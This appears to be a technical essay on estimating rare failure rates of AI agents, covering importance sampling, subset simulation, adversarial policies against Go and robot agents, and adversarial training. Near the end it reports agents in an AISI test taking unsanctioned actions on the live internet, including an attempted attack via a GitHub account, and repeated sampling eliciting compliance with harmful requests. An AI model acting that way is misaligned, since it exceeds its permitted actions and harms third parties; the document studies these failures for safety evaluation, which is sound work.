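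Without such an assumption, an evaluator can still report a cautious upper limit next to the estimate. In a typical test with the flawed predictor, about 9,090 runs come from outside K and none of them fails. The predictor gives every condition outside K the same score, so these runs sample them fairly, and by the rule of three the failure probability there is below about 0.033%. Adding the estimate for K gives a limit of about 0.034%, which is no better than the 0.03% from 10,000 random runs without a failure. The predictor improves the estimate of the risk inside K, but the evaluator can claim a lower total only by trusting its low scores elsewhere.

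### A different test distribution

Even a precise estimate of p applies only to the test distribution. If H makes up 1% of initial conditions in deployment instead of 0.1%, the same agent fails with probability $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$, which is 5.5 times as high.

Importance sampling can sometimes correct for this without any new runs. Hesterberg points out that one set of runs can serve several target distributions because only the weights have to change. With the perfect predictor, half of the 10,000 runs came from H, so the evaluator can multiply the weight of each failure there by ten to get the new failure probability. With the flawed predictor, there are usually no failures from H to reweight. The estimate stays near $10^{-5}$, which is now one eleventh of the true value instead of half, so poor coverage and a change of distribution can make each other worse.

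Reweighting also requires the evaluator to know how likely each condition is in the new setting, and it can't account for conditions that the old test distribution never produces. The humanoid's starting poses all came from runs in which another trained agent stayed upright. A rate of one fall in 110,000 episodes therefore applies only to poses that a competent controller reached and survived, and doesn't estimate how often a robot would fall after being pushed or slipping on ice. Reweighting the starting poses also can't correct for changes in the randomness that the evaluator can't control. For example, every $f_*(x)$ may change if the simulator's physics differs from that of a real floor.

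## Using graded danger scores instead of a learned predictor

DeepMind's failure predictor learns from episodes labelled only as failed or not failed. Many tests allow a finer measurement. For example, a car may finish a lap without crashing but come within centimetres of the wall, so an evaluator can use the smallest gap during each run as its *graded score*. Lower scores indicate more dangerous runs, and a run counts as a failure if its score drops to a fixed threshold. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists miss distance, or how close two vehicles came to each other, as a common choice for collisions. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the shortest time to collision during the run.

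An evaluator with a graded danger score doesn't need weaker agents or a training log. The search can move from ordinary runs to near misses and then to failures.

### The cross-entropy method

Suppose a single number x describes how severe the bends on a track are. In the test distribution, x follows a standard normal curve, and the agent crashes whenever x exceeds about 4.26, which happens on one track in 100,000. The gap to the wall shrinks steadily as x rises. A thousand random runs will almost certainly contain no crash, but they do show which tracks came closest to one. The *cross-entropy method* uses those tracks to decide where to test next:

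1. Run the agent on 1,000 tracks from the current sampling distribution, which at the start is the test distribution.
2. Select the 10% of runs with the lowest scores. (Evaluators usually choose a share between 1% and 20%.)
3. Give each selected run its importance-sampling weight and fit a new sampling distribution to the weighted runs. In this example, the new distribution is a normal curve centred on their weighted average.
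4. Repeat until at least 10% of the runs in a round are crashes, then fit once more, to the crashes alone.
5. Draw a final set of tracks from the fitted distribution and estimate the failure probability from the weighted crashes.

| Round | Average x of the tracks sampled | Expected crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 170 |
| Final | 4.5 | 580 |

The four rounds take 4,000 runs and give an estimate with a standard error of about 7%. Random testing would need about 21 million runs to reach the same precision.

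The example is favourable because it has a single danger zone, which suits a normal curve. If the car also crashed whenever x fell below −4.26, the selected tracks would come from both ends and their average would be close to zero. The sampling distribution would then stay where it was, or drift by chance towards one end and miss the other.

### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* keeps a population of actual test cases, so the tester does not have to guess the shape of the sampling distribution. Corso and colleagues describe essentially the same procedure under the name *multilevel splitting* and trace it to Kahn and Harris in 1951. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) credits Au and Beck (2001) with the version that engineers use.

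The evaluator runs the agent on 1,000 random initial conditions and keeps the 100 with the lowest scores, which are the most dangerous. The highest score among those 100 becomes the first level, $L_1$. The evaluator copies the 100 cases until there are 1,000 again, makes a small random change to each copy, and runs the agent on the result. The changed case can replace the old one only if its score is at or below $L_1$. If the new condition is also half as likely as the old one under the test distribution, the evaluator accepts the change only half the time. This ensures that the population follows the test distribution, restricted to runs at least as dangerous as $L_1$. The 100 lowest-scoring cases in the new population set the next level, and the process continues until at least a tenth of the population fails.

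Writing s for the score and $L_K$ for the failure threshold, with $L_0$ infinite, the failure probability is a product of much larger probabilities:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \le L_k \mid s \le L_{k-1}).$$

If p is $10^{-5}$, five levels of 0.1 are enough. When every level has N independent runs, the squared relative error of the estimate is approximately the sum of the squared relative errors at the levels:

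$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{1-p_k}{N p_k} = 5 \times \frac{0.9}{1{,}000 \times 0.1} = 0.045.$$

The square root is 0.21, so 5,000 runs give a relative error of about 21%. Random testing needs roughly $1/(p\,\varepsilon^2)$ runs for a relative error of ε, which is 2.2 million here. If failures were ten times rarer, subset simulation would need a sixth level and another 1,000 runs, and its error would rise to 23%. Random testing would need more than 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

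The number of levels is a compromise. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains that the probability of reaching each level from the one before must be neither so small that reaching it is itself a rare event nor so large that the method needs a great many levels. If the same 5,000 runs were divided between only two levels, the relative error in the example would be about 50%.

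Real tests fall short of these figures because the copies are not independent. Ten copies of one near miss, each with a slightly altered bend, give much less information than ten separate near misses. The evaluator can let each copy take more random steps before measuring the next level, but every step requires another run. Ten steps per copy would raise the total from 5,000 runs to 41,000, still about 54 times fewer than random testing needs.

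### Results on roads, race tracks and rockets

O'Kelly and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. One car was under test, and the other five followed driving policies learned from recorded traffic. About 500 numbers determined the five cars' starting positions, speeds and driving styles. Under the fitted distribution, cars boxed in the one under test, and those behind it were about 20% faster.

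The researchers report that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing, counting only the runs after fitting. For a car that relied mainly on lidar, a laser range sensor, they used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to fit the distribution and another 100,000 for the estimate. The rarest event, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, had an estimated probability of $2.0 \times 10^{-5}$ with a standard error of $0.9 \times 10^{-5}$. If they had spent all 600,000 runs on random testing, the standard error would have been about half as large.

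For a second car, which also used camera images, they fitted the distribution in 20 rounds of 1,000 runs. Another 50,000 runs for the estimate gave a standard error of $1.8 \times 10^{-5}$ on the rarest event. Random testing with the same total of 70,000 runs would have given roughly $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The method did save effort here, though by much less than a factor of 20.

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compares random testing with multilevel splitting and a new method, neural bridge sampling. The new method replaces the hard levels of multilevel splitting with a gradual preference for low scores that grows stronger each round. It also uses the gradient of the score to find which change to a test case would lower the score fastest, and trains a network to reshape the space of test cases so that the random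 steps cover it more easily.

Each method was allowed the same number of runs on a given task, between 50,000 and 100,000. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared errors.

| Task | Failure probability | Random testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
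| Rocket landing, second design | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Car racing, AttentionAgentRacer | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, WorldModelRacer | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

For the rockets, 100 numbers describe the wind gusts during the flight, and the score is the rocket's distance from the centre of the landing pad. The levels work well because a slightly stronger gust usually pushes the rocket slightly further from the centre.

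In MountainCar, a small car has to climb out of a valley. Other researchers had formally verified its controller for a range of starting positions at zero speed. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, it failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failures form a thin, irregular region that small random steps rarely hit. Sinha and colleagues conclude that multilevel splitting did worse than random testing there, but ten trials are too few to be sure. At this failure rate, 100,000 random runs should have a relative error of about 79%, so the 49% they measured for random testing was probably luck.

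The racing task is the closest to DeepMind's driving test. The agents are neural networks, and each track is described by 24 numbers. A run counts as a failure if its total reward is 150 or less, compared with averages of 903 and 899 for the two agents. On this task, ordinary multilevel splitting barely improved on random testing. Neural bridge sampling did much better, although the simulator provides no gradients and the researchers had to approximate them with a statistical model of the score.

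### DeepMind's missing comparison

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato and colleagues say they didn't compare their approach with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation because their failure signal is yes or no. With that signal, neither method can get past the first round. A thousand random episodes of the humanoid agent almost never contain a fall, so the runs almost always all have the same score, and the evaluator has no basis for choosing the worst 10%. A method that works with yes-or-no outcomes also applies to failures for which nobody can devise a sensible score.

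Both test domains offer graded scores. For the humanoid, the yes-or-no failure signal comes from applying a cut-off to head height, which is a graded score. The driving simulator detects contact with walls, so it can presumably also measure the distance to them. Discarding this information made sense if Uesato and colleagues wanted a general method, but someone evaluating these particular agents would have no reason to do so.

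Subset simulation and DeepMind's estimator could have needed similar numbers of episodes. DeepMind's estimator needed 15,000 to put the humanoid's failure probability within a factor of three in 95% of tests. Under ideal independence, subset simulation would need five levels of about 140 runs each, or 700 in total, to do the same. It could therefore take about 25 random steps per copy before it needed more episodes than DeepMind's estimator. For the car, which crashes about 100 times as often, DeepMind's estimator needed only 750 episodes, so the limit would be about four steps per copy.

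Sinha and colleagues' racing results suggest that such a short walk might not have been enough on race tracks. The method's success on the humanoid is harder to predict because it would depend on whether a low head early in the episode was a good sign of a later fall. Without a comparison of the two methods, DeepMind's results support using a learned predictor when the outcome is yes or no, but they don't show that it is better than a graded score when one is available.

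### When the score gives no warning

A graded score helps only if runs get gradually worse on the way to failure. Suppose a car crashes on one track in 100,000. Half of the crashes happen in tight bends, where the car often comes close to the wall. The other half happen on straight tracks where a rare pattern of kerbs makes an otherwise perfectly centred car swerve into the wall.

In 99.5% of tests, the first 1,000 runs of subset simulation contain no kerb crash. The straight tracks then score as very safe, the population moves towards tight bends, and small changes to those tracks never lead back to the kerbs. The estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5% of tests, one kerb crash appears in the first round, survives every selection and multiplies. After three rounds it fills the surviving tenth of the population, and the estimate is about $10^{-3}$, a hundred times too high.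 Using levels doesn't remove the learned predictor's coverage problem, because a misleading score can make the search miss a group of failures just as a wrong prediction can.

The definition of the score also affects which failures the search finds. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car under test and ended the simulation when its body touched an obstacle. Because a car is narrower than it is long, an obstacle that hits the side gets closer to the centre than one that hits the front or rear, which gives a lower and therefore more dangerous score. As a result, the most dangerous runs by this measure included many sideswipes. An evaluator looking for the most harmful crashes would need a different score, perhaps one that included impact speed.

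A score that combines several quantities can fail to reflect changes in one of them. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Corso and colleagues describe a standard way to turn such a rule into a number. Here, it takes how far each distance exceeds its limit and uses the larger result. If the aircraft are 5,000 feet apart horizontally, the score is 4,500 whether they are at the same altitude or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so it doesn't guide the search toward bringing their altitudes together. Dividing each excess by its limit would help in this case, but Corso and colleagues caution that the right scale isn't always known in advance.

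Measuring an agent's progress towards success can mislead in the same way as measuring its progress towards failure. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examines a method that estimates how often an AI agent completes a task by dividing the task into milestones. Using milestones reduces the estimate's variance but biases it.

After finding a failure, an evaluator can check the score by moving the initial condition toward the failure in small steps and rerunning the agent at each step. If the score worsens gradually, its intermediate levels can guide the search. If it doesn't worsen until the last step, the evaluator should suspect that there are other failures like this one that the search can't reach.

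### What the simulator has to allow

Both methods need more control over the tests than DeepMind's method, which only has to draw test cases and score them. The cross-entropy method has to compute how likely each test case is under the test distribution, and subset simulation has to make small changes to a case. Both are easy for DeepMind's race tracks, which are each defined by 12 numbers. The humanoid's starting poses come from a list of recordings, with no formula for their probability, and an arbitrary change to a joint angle would produce a pose that isn't on the list. An evaluator could move between similar recorded poses instead, but would first have to decide what counts as similar.

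Randomness during the run causes more trouble. Suppose a humanoid almost falls because of a stumble that happens once in 1,000 runs from that pose. If each copy runs with fresh randomness, nearly all of them will walk on normally and subset simulation will reject them. The method remains valid, but its population ends up consisting of duplicates. An evaluator could avoid this by restarting from a simulator state saved just before the stumble, or by treating the random numbers as part of the test case and changing a few at a time, but DeepMind's formulation doesn't give the evaluator that control.

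*Adaptive stress testing* is designed for simulators whose randomness the evaluator can control. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chooses a disturbance at every step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's slow response. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. The rewards in a failing run add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the adversary learns to find the most likely failure. For example, a collision that requires one 1-in-1,000 delay scores −6.9, which is higher than the −11.5 for a collision that requires five separate 1-in-10 events.

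*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how the method was used on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The researchers searched for near mid-air collisions in encounters involving two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, and reported the results to its developers. The simulator contained detailed models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the adversary controlled the simulator by choosing the seeds of its random number generators, so it didn't have to set every disturbance directly.

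Many unlikely routes to a collision can together be more probable than the most likely one, so finding the most likely failure isn't enough to determine how often the system fails. Evaluators of these systems therefore also use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability, as *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains.

### Choosing a method

Random testing is usually the best choice for failures more common than about one in 1,000. On a simple test problem, Sinha and colleagues found that above that rate, the more elaborate methods were less efficient than random testing because of their setup runs.

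The failure predictor is the natural option when failures are rarer, the outcome is only yes or no, and the developer has kept the training log. Corso and colleagues consider it well suited to systems that learn. A hand-written collision avoidance system has no training log, but an evaluator can still test it with a graded score.

The cross-entropy method is simple and efficient when a few numbers describe each test and the danger appears to lie in one direction. Subset simulation is the safer choice when there are several danger zones or many inputs, and neural bridge sampling is worth the extra work if the evaluator can obtain or approximate gradients. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, already use techniques similar to subset simulation, and they named the large number of inputs in a traffic scenario as the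 main limitation. The rocket results show that 100 inputs need not be too many when the score changes smoothly, so the number of inputs alone is a poor reason to rule the method out.

If most of the danger comes from events during the run, choosing starting conditions won't reveal much. In that case, an evaluator who controls the simulator's randomness should try adaptive stress testing, which chooses the random events at each step to find likely failures. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to these step-by-step choices for evaluators who also need a failure probability.

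A developer with both a training log and a graded score can use the predictor to choose a first batch of dangerous starting conditions, including some without near misses, and then explore around them with subset simulation. The failures found this way are useful for debugging, but estimating the failure probability still requires either drawing the initial population from the test distribution or using weights that correct for the predictor's choices.

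## Choosing and repairing agents with the failures found

A developer can use failure estimates to decide which version of an agent to deploy, and can train the agent on the failures found. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* tested using the estimates to choose between agents, but only proposed training on the failures. Later researchers retrained systems on failures an adversary had found, and most reported that a new adversary could still beat the retrained systems.

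### Picking one version out of 50

Uesato and colleagues took 50 saved versions of the humanoid agent, evenly spaced through training but excluding the beginning, when the agent falls often. They asked which version an evaluator using either random testing or the estimator guided by their failure predictor would pick as safest after a given number of test episodes. The evaluator picks the version with the lowest estimated failure probability, breaking ties at random.

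Random testing left 36 of the 50 versions tied with an estimated failure probability of zero, because none of them had fallen by the end of the test. The researchers mention a total of 500,000 episodes, which is 10,000 per version if divided evenly. A version that falls once in 10,000 episodes on average will often complete that many without falling, so the 36 could easily include weak versions as well as strong ones. The estimator quickly made the weak versions fall by starting them from dangerous poses. The version selected with the estimator completed more than three times as many episodes per fall as the one selected by random testing.

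Choosing at random among tied versions is risky mainly because of the worst ones. Suppose 30 of the 36 fall once in 100,000 episodes and the other six fall once in 10,000. The average failure probability is then 1 in 40,000, and the six worst versions account for two-thirds of it.

The researchers ran each version 160,000 times from random poses to find out which were actually safer. These eight million episodes took 231 processor-days and were about 29 times as many as the agent was trained on. The measurement was still rough for the best versions, because a version that falls once in 110,000 episodes has a 23% chance of not falling in 160,000. Two versions never fell. Uesato and colleagues counted each as falling once in 160,000 episodes, which makes the reported advantage conservative.

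Choosing the version with the lowest of 50 estimates favours versions whose risk the estimator underestimates. Suppose version A falls once in 50,000 episodes, always from poses that the predictor scores high. Version B falls once in 25,000, but three-quarters of its falls come from poses that the predictor scores low and the test rarely includes. A typical estimate for B is one fall in 100,000, so B appears to fall half as often as A, although it actually falls twice as often. The 160,000 random runs per version show that such errors didn't spoil DeepMind's selection. An evaluator without that check should at least estimate the chosen version's failure probability again with new episodes, since the first estimate is probably too low.

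### Why the last version was not the safest

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing a version with their estimator would have been better than simply deploying the final one. Robustness rose and fell during training, whereas average return usually rises fairly steadily. Some of the variation among the best versions must be measurement noise, since a very robust agent falls only a few times in 160,000 runs.

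The researchers attribute this to training, which also relies on random sampling and so seldom exposes the agent to the failures it would have to correct. Saved versions were roughly 4,800 episodes apart, or about 1.75% of training. If an update raises the failure rate from once in 110,000 episodes to once in 20,000, the agent has a 79% chance of reaching the next saved version without a fall, in which case nothing in its rewards shows that the update did harm. The noisier copies of the agent fall more often, which provides some extra warning. Ordinary rewards arrive in every episode, so training can correct a drop in average performance much sooner.

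In games, a developer can also compare agents by playing them against each other, but the winner isn't necessarily the hardest to exploit. In a digital card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although this rests on one training run per agent. In one turn-based game in *GARIP* (2026), however, the agent that beat the others head to head was also the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent won only 25% of games against it. In Connect Four, the same training method produced an agent that lost 79% of games to such an opponent.

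### Repairs made in advance

DeepMind's researchers made both agents more reliable before testing them. Training the car on tracks with sharper turns cut its failure probability about 20-fold. The median car crashed once in 1,000 episodes, so without the harder tracks it would have crashed roughly once in 50. Making the car always take its most likely action, instead of sampling from several, roughly halved the failure probability.

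For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 demonstrations from the separately trained agent that had also supplied the starting poses. These demonstrations made up half of every training batch and reduced the failure rate about four-fold. The researchers report these figures as training details, not as a study of repair methods. The methods also require someone to know that sharp turns are dangerous, or to already have an agent that stands well.

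Uesato and colleagues suggested training agents on the failures that a search finds, but didn't try it. The retrained agents in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* learned to handle every failure found, but they may still have failed in other situations.

Suppose a humanoid agent falls once in 50,000 episodes, with half the falls from backward leans and half from crossed legs, and the predictor recognises only the backward leans. The search finds 100 falls, all from backward leans. Retraining eliminates falls of this kind, so the agent passes all 100 old cases. A second search with the same predictor finds nothing, because it keeps choosing backward leans. The agent still falls once in 100,000 episodes, so the repair has only halved the risk.

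### A retrained runner and a new opponent

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of repair with an adversary that was itself a reinforcement-learning agent. In one game, a simulated humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by *self-play*, or practising against versions of its opponent that were learning alongside it. The researchers kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many timesteps as the runner had trained for.

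The new blocker won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a typical starting position, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw.

The researchers then retrained the runner against this adversary for 20 million timesteps, as long as the adversary itself had trained (Gleave 2020, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*). The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play well against the normal blocker. Another that faced each opponent in half of its episodes did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

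The retrained runners held up against the old adversary, but when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against them, these won "at equal or greater rates than before" by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave takes this as a sign that the runner had become meaningfully more robust, since an opponent now had to touch it to win. That is a fair point about the kind of weakness that remained, but the runner still lost at least as often. The result also comes from only one runner in one game.

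### Hardening a Go program

Go programs suggest that more skill or practice would not necessarily solve the problem. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that beats it, even though the adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the ring, because KataGo misjudges how vulnerable the ring is. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

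KataGo's developers began adding positions from this *cyclic attack* to its training in December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 version won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary, even without looking ahead. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against later versions. The table includes two earlier results for comparison. *Visits* measure how much KataGo searches before each move, and it needs about 64 to play at a superhuman level.

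| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |

The gift attack exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The developers added positions from both December attacks to the training data in February 2024, but the May version still lost most of its games to another cyclic attack. The attacks' win rates don't reliably measure progress, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo searched more in some tests. More search helps KataGo.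 The new cyclic attack on the December version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, which did the research.

To test whether the developers had used too few attacks, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and repair for nine rounds. In each round they retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the repaired program. The final program beat all eight earlier adversaries. The ninth, trained against it with 26% of the program's computation, won 42% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had never seen the intermediate programs, used less than 5% of the program's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Nine rounds of repair had made attacks more difficult at high search levels but hadn't removed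 the weakness.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings of stones, varying only the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which hardly matter to a human defender. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautioned against putting much weight on the particular variants. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule that covers them. A program with a different network design, a vision transformer, still lost 78% of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training only against similar opponents may do little to make a program explore such positions.

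### Newer attempts

Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, League and PSRO, in a two-player fighting game. The resulting agents were generally harder to exploit than one trained in a single-player setting, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat every agent more than half the time. Human players could also beat them fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments.

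*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) is more encouraging. An agent trained with the paper's method scored 0.93 at the end of training, and 0.84 and 0.85 against two kinds of adversary trained to find its weaknesses. A third kind reduced its score to zero, but that adversary could sabotage the game. The agent may be robust against opponents that leave it a fair chance, at least in the small game used for these scores.

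The same pattern appears outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a learning adversary to attack a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced the adversary's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. An adversary trained from scratch against the retrained network found a different main weakness.

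These adversaries mostly had more freedom than DeepMind's. A Go opponent chooses every move it plays and can steer the program into positions that wouldn't occur in an ordinary game, while DeepMind's adversary can only select starting conditions from the test distribution. So the Go results don't show that retraining would fail to lower the humanoid's failure probability. Retraining that removes a common kind of fall without creating new ones lowers that probability, even if an adversary can still find another kind.

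### A repair that ordinary tests could not detect

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to repair a text classifier that was already very reliable. A language model continued short stories, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote examples with injuries that the classifier would miss, and the researchers retrained it on these. They then added automatic paraphrases, and finally examples that contractors wrote with a tool that suggested word changes.

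After all the retraining, contractors took 26 minutes to find a new failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Performance on ordinary text did not visibly improve. In a test of about 100,000 passages containing 2,447 injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two. These counts are too small to rule out a real change, since two misses are compatible with a true average from about 0.2 to 7. Ziegler told Filan, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the gains were mainly against the kinds of attack used in training. The original aim, according to Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, was a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell.

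Much of the filter's reliability came from a simpler measure, which was to reject anything the classifier scored above about 0.2%. At that threshold, Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected around a quarter of harmless passages, but raters found the remaining stories about as good as before. This works when the model can easily try another sentence, but a humanoid that is already falling can't try again.

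The new failures also worked nearly as well against the earlier classifiers, so most were old weaknesses that nobody had found. Gleave and colleagues' second adversaries likewise beat the original runner. In both cases, the first search had found only some of the failures, and the repair fixed little beyond those.

### Testing after a repair

After retraining, a developer should rerun the old failures. If the agent fails them again, the repair hasn't worked. But passing them is little evidence that the agent will avoid other failures, because it has now trained on the old ones. To search for other failures, the developer should train a new adversary against the repaired agent.

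A new adversary can sensibly start from either the latest or an early version of the old one. Continuing to train the latest version can quickly find variants of a known attack, as it did for most of the cyclic attacks on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from an early version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The search also has to run long enough for the adversary to adapt. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026), an attacker revised its strategy after each round against a fixed opponent, and the scores of all eight methods under test fell over the early rounds, so stopping after the first round would have made every method look safer than it was.

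With DeepMind's approach, the developer would train a new failure predictor on a log that includes the repair. This may be harder than training the first one, because a successful repair leaves fewer failures to learn from. Random poses and a second kind of predictor would give some protection against missing the same failures as the first predictor.

The developer should then compare the repaired agent with the earlier versions on both ordinary performance and failure probability. Retraining made Gleave and colleagues' runner worse against its normal opponent, and the humanoid's robustness sometimes fell without any repair. The retraining episodes can't be used to estimate failure probability, because dangerous situations are far more common in them than in the agent's normal operation.

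## Testing language-model agents for rare failures

A language-model agent works on a task by writing commands to tools such as a web browser or terminal, reading the results and choosing the next command. As with DeepMind's humanoid, the rarer a catastrophic failure is, the more runs an evaluator needs to estimate how often it happens. But some of the conditions that made the 2018 methods work don't hold for language-model agents.

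### A failure rate that random testing can measure

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran agents 122 times on cyber-security challenges. It later found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of an attempted attack. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm from them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment.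 It had also switched off the developers' cyber-security filters. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) dates the disclosure to 4 August, when a second testing firm reported similar incidents.

Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of about 8%. At that rate, 35 random runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure, and 122 runs are enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 4% and 15%, so a failure predictor would save almost no testing. But the 8% is an average over seven models, and the runs may not have been independent, since some agents left accounts and materials online that later agents could reuse.

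If the failure rate were one in a million, 122 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing a failure. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three million runs without a failure to support a claim that the rate is no higher than that. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query language models billions of times a day. At one failure per million queries, a billion queries a day would produce a thousand failures. Agent runs are longer and presumably fewer, but ten million a day would still produce ten failures.

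### Which of the 2018 conditions still hold

DeepMind's researchers defined the test distribution themselves and could sample from it as often as they liked. Nobody can write down the distribution of what people will ask an agent to do, but a developer can sample from past conversations. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method removes an older model's reply from a recorded conversation, has a new model write another, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. The news site AlgeriaTech reports that the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5 and occasionally by a factor of ten. The method is still random testing, so it can miss rare failures. According to the same report, it can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. An outside evaluator seldom has access to such conversations, and future users may ask for different things.

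An artificial distribution of prompts is easier to work with. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) draw a short list of numbers from a normal distribution and use a fixed rule to convert it into a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Small changes to the numbers then produce related prompts, which subset simulation requires. Using reply length as a graded danger score, they could estimate how often a model produces an excessively long reply with as few as 200 evaluations. The method needs only prompts and replies, so it also worked on two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the estimates varied a lot with the choice of prompt distribution, and the researchers caution that the estimates are reference measures, not rates to expect in use.

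A program can recognise only narrowly defined failures, such as the deletion of a particular file. For harmful advice or deception, evaluators often use another language model as a judge. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000. If the agent fails once in a million runs, about 99 of every 100 flagged runs are false alarms. People can recheck the flagged runs, but they can't reread the millions of unflagged ones to find failures the judge missed. If the judge misses half of the failures, the estimated failure rate will be about half the true rate, however many runs are tested.

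Repeated runs take little time for short replies but a lot for long tasks. Three million humanoid episodes would take about 87 processor-days at DeepMind's speed. Three million one-hour agent runs would take about 340 years of running time, although an evaluator could run many at once. The evaluator also has to return the environment to the same state before each run, which is possible for a simulated computer but not for the live internet.

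### Making a less safe version on purpose

The continuation approach relied on weaker versions of the agent that failed in related ways, and researchers have deliberately built such versions of language models. Angell and colleagues first showed that testing one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random variation, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For another model, Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

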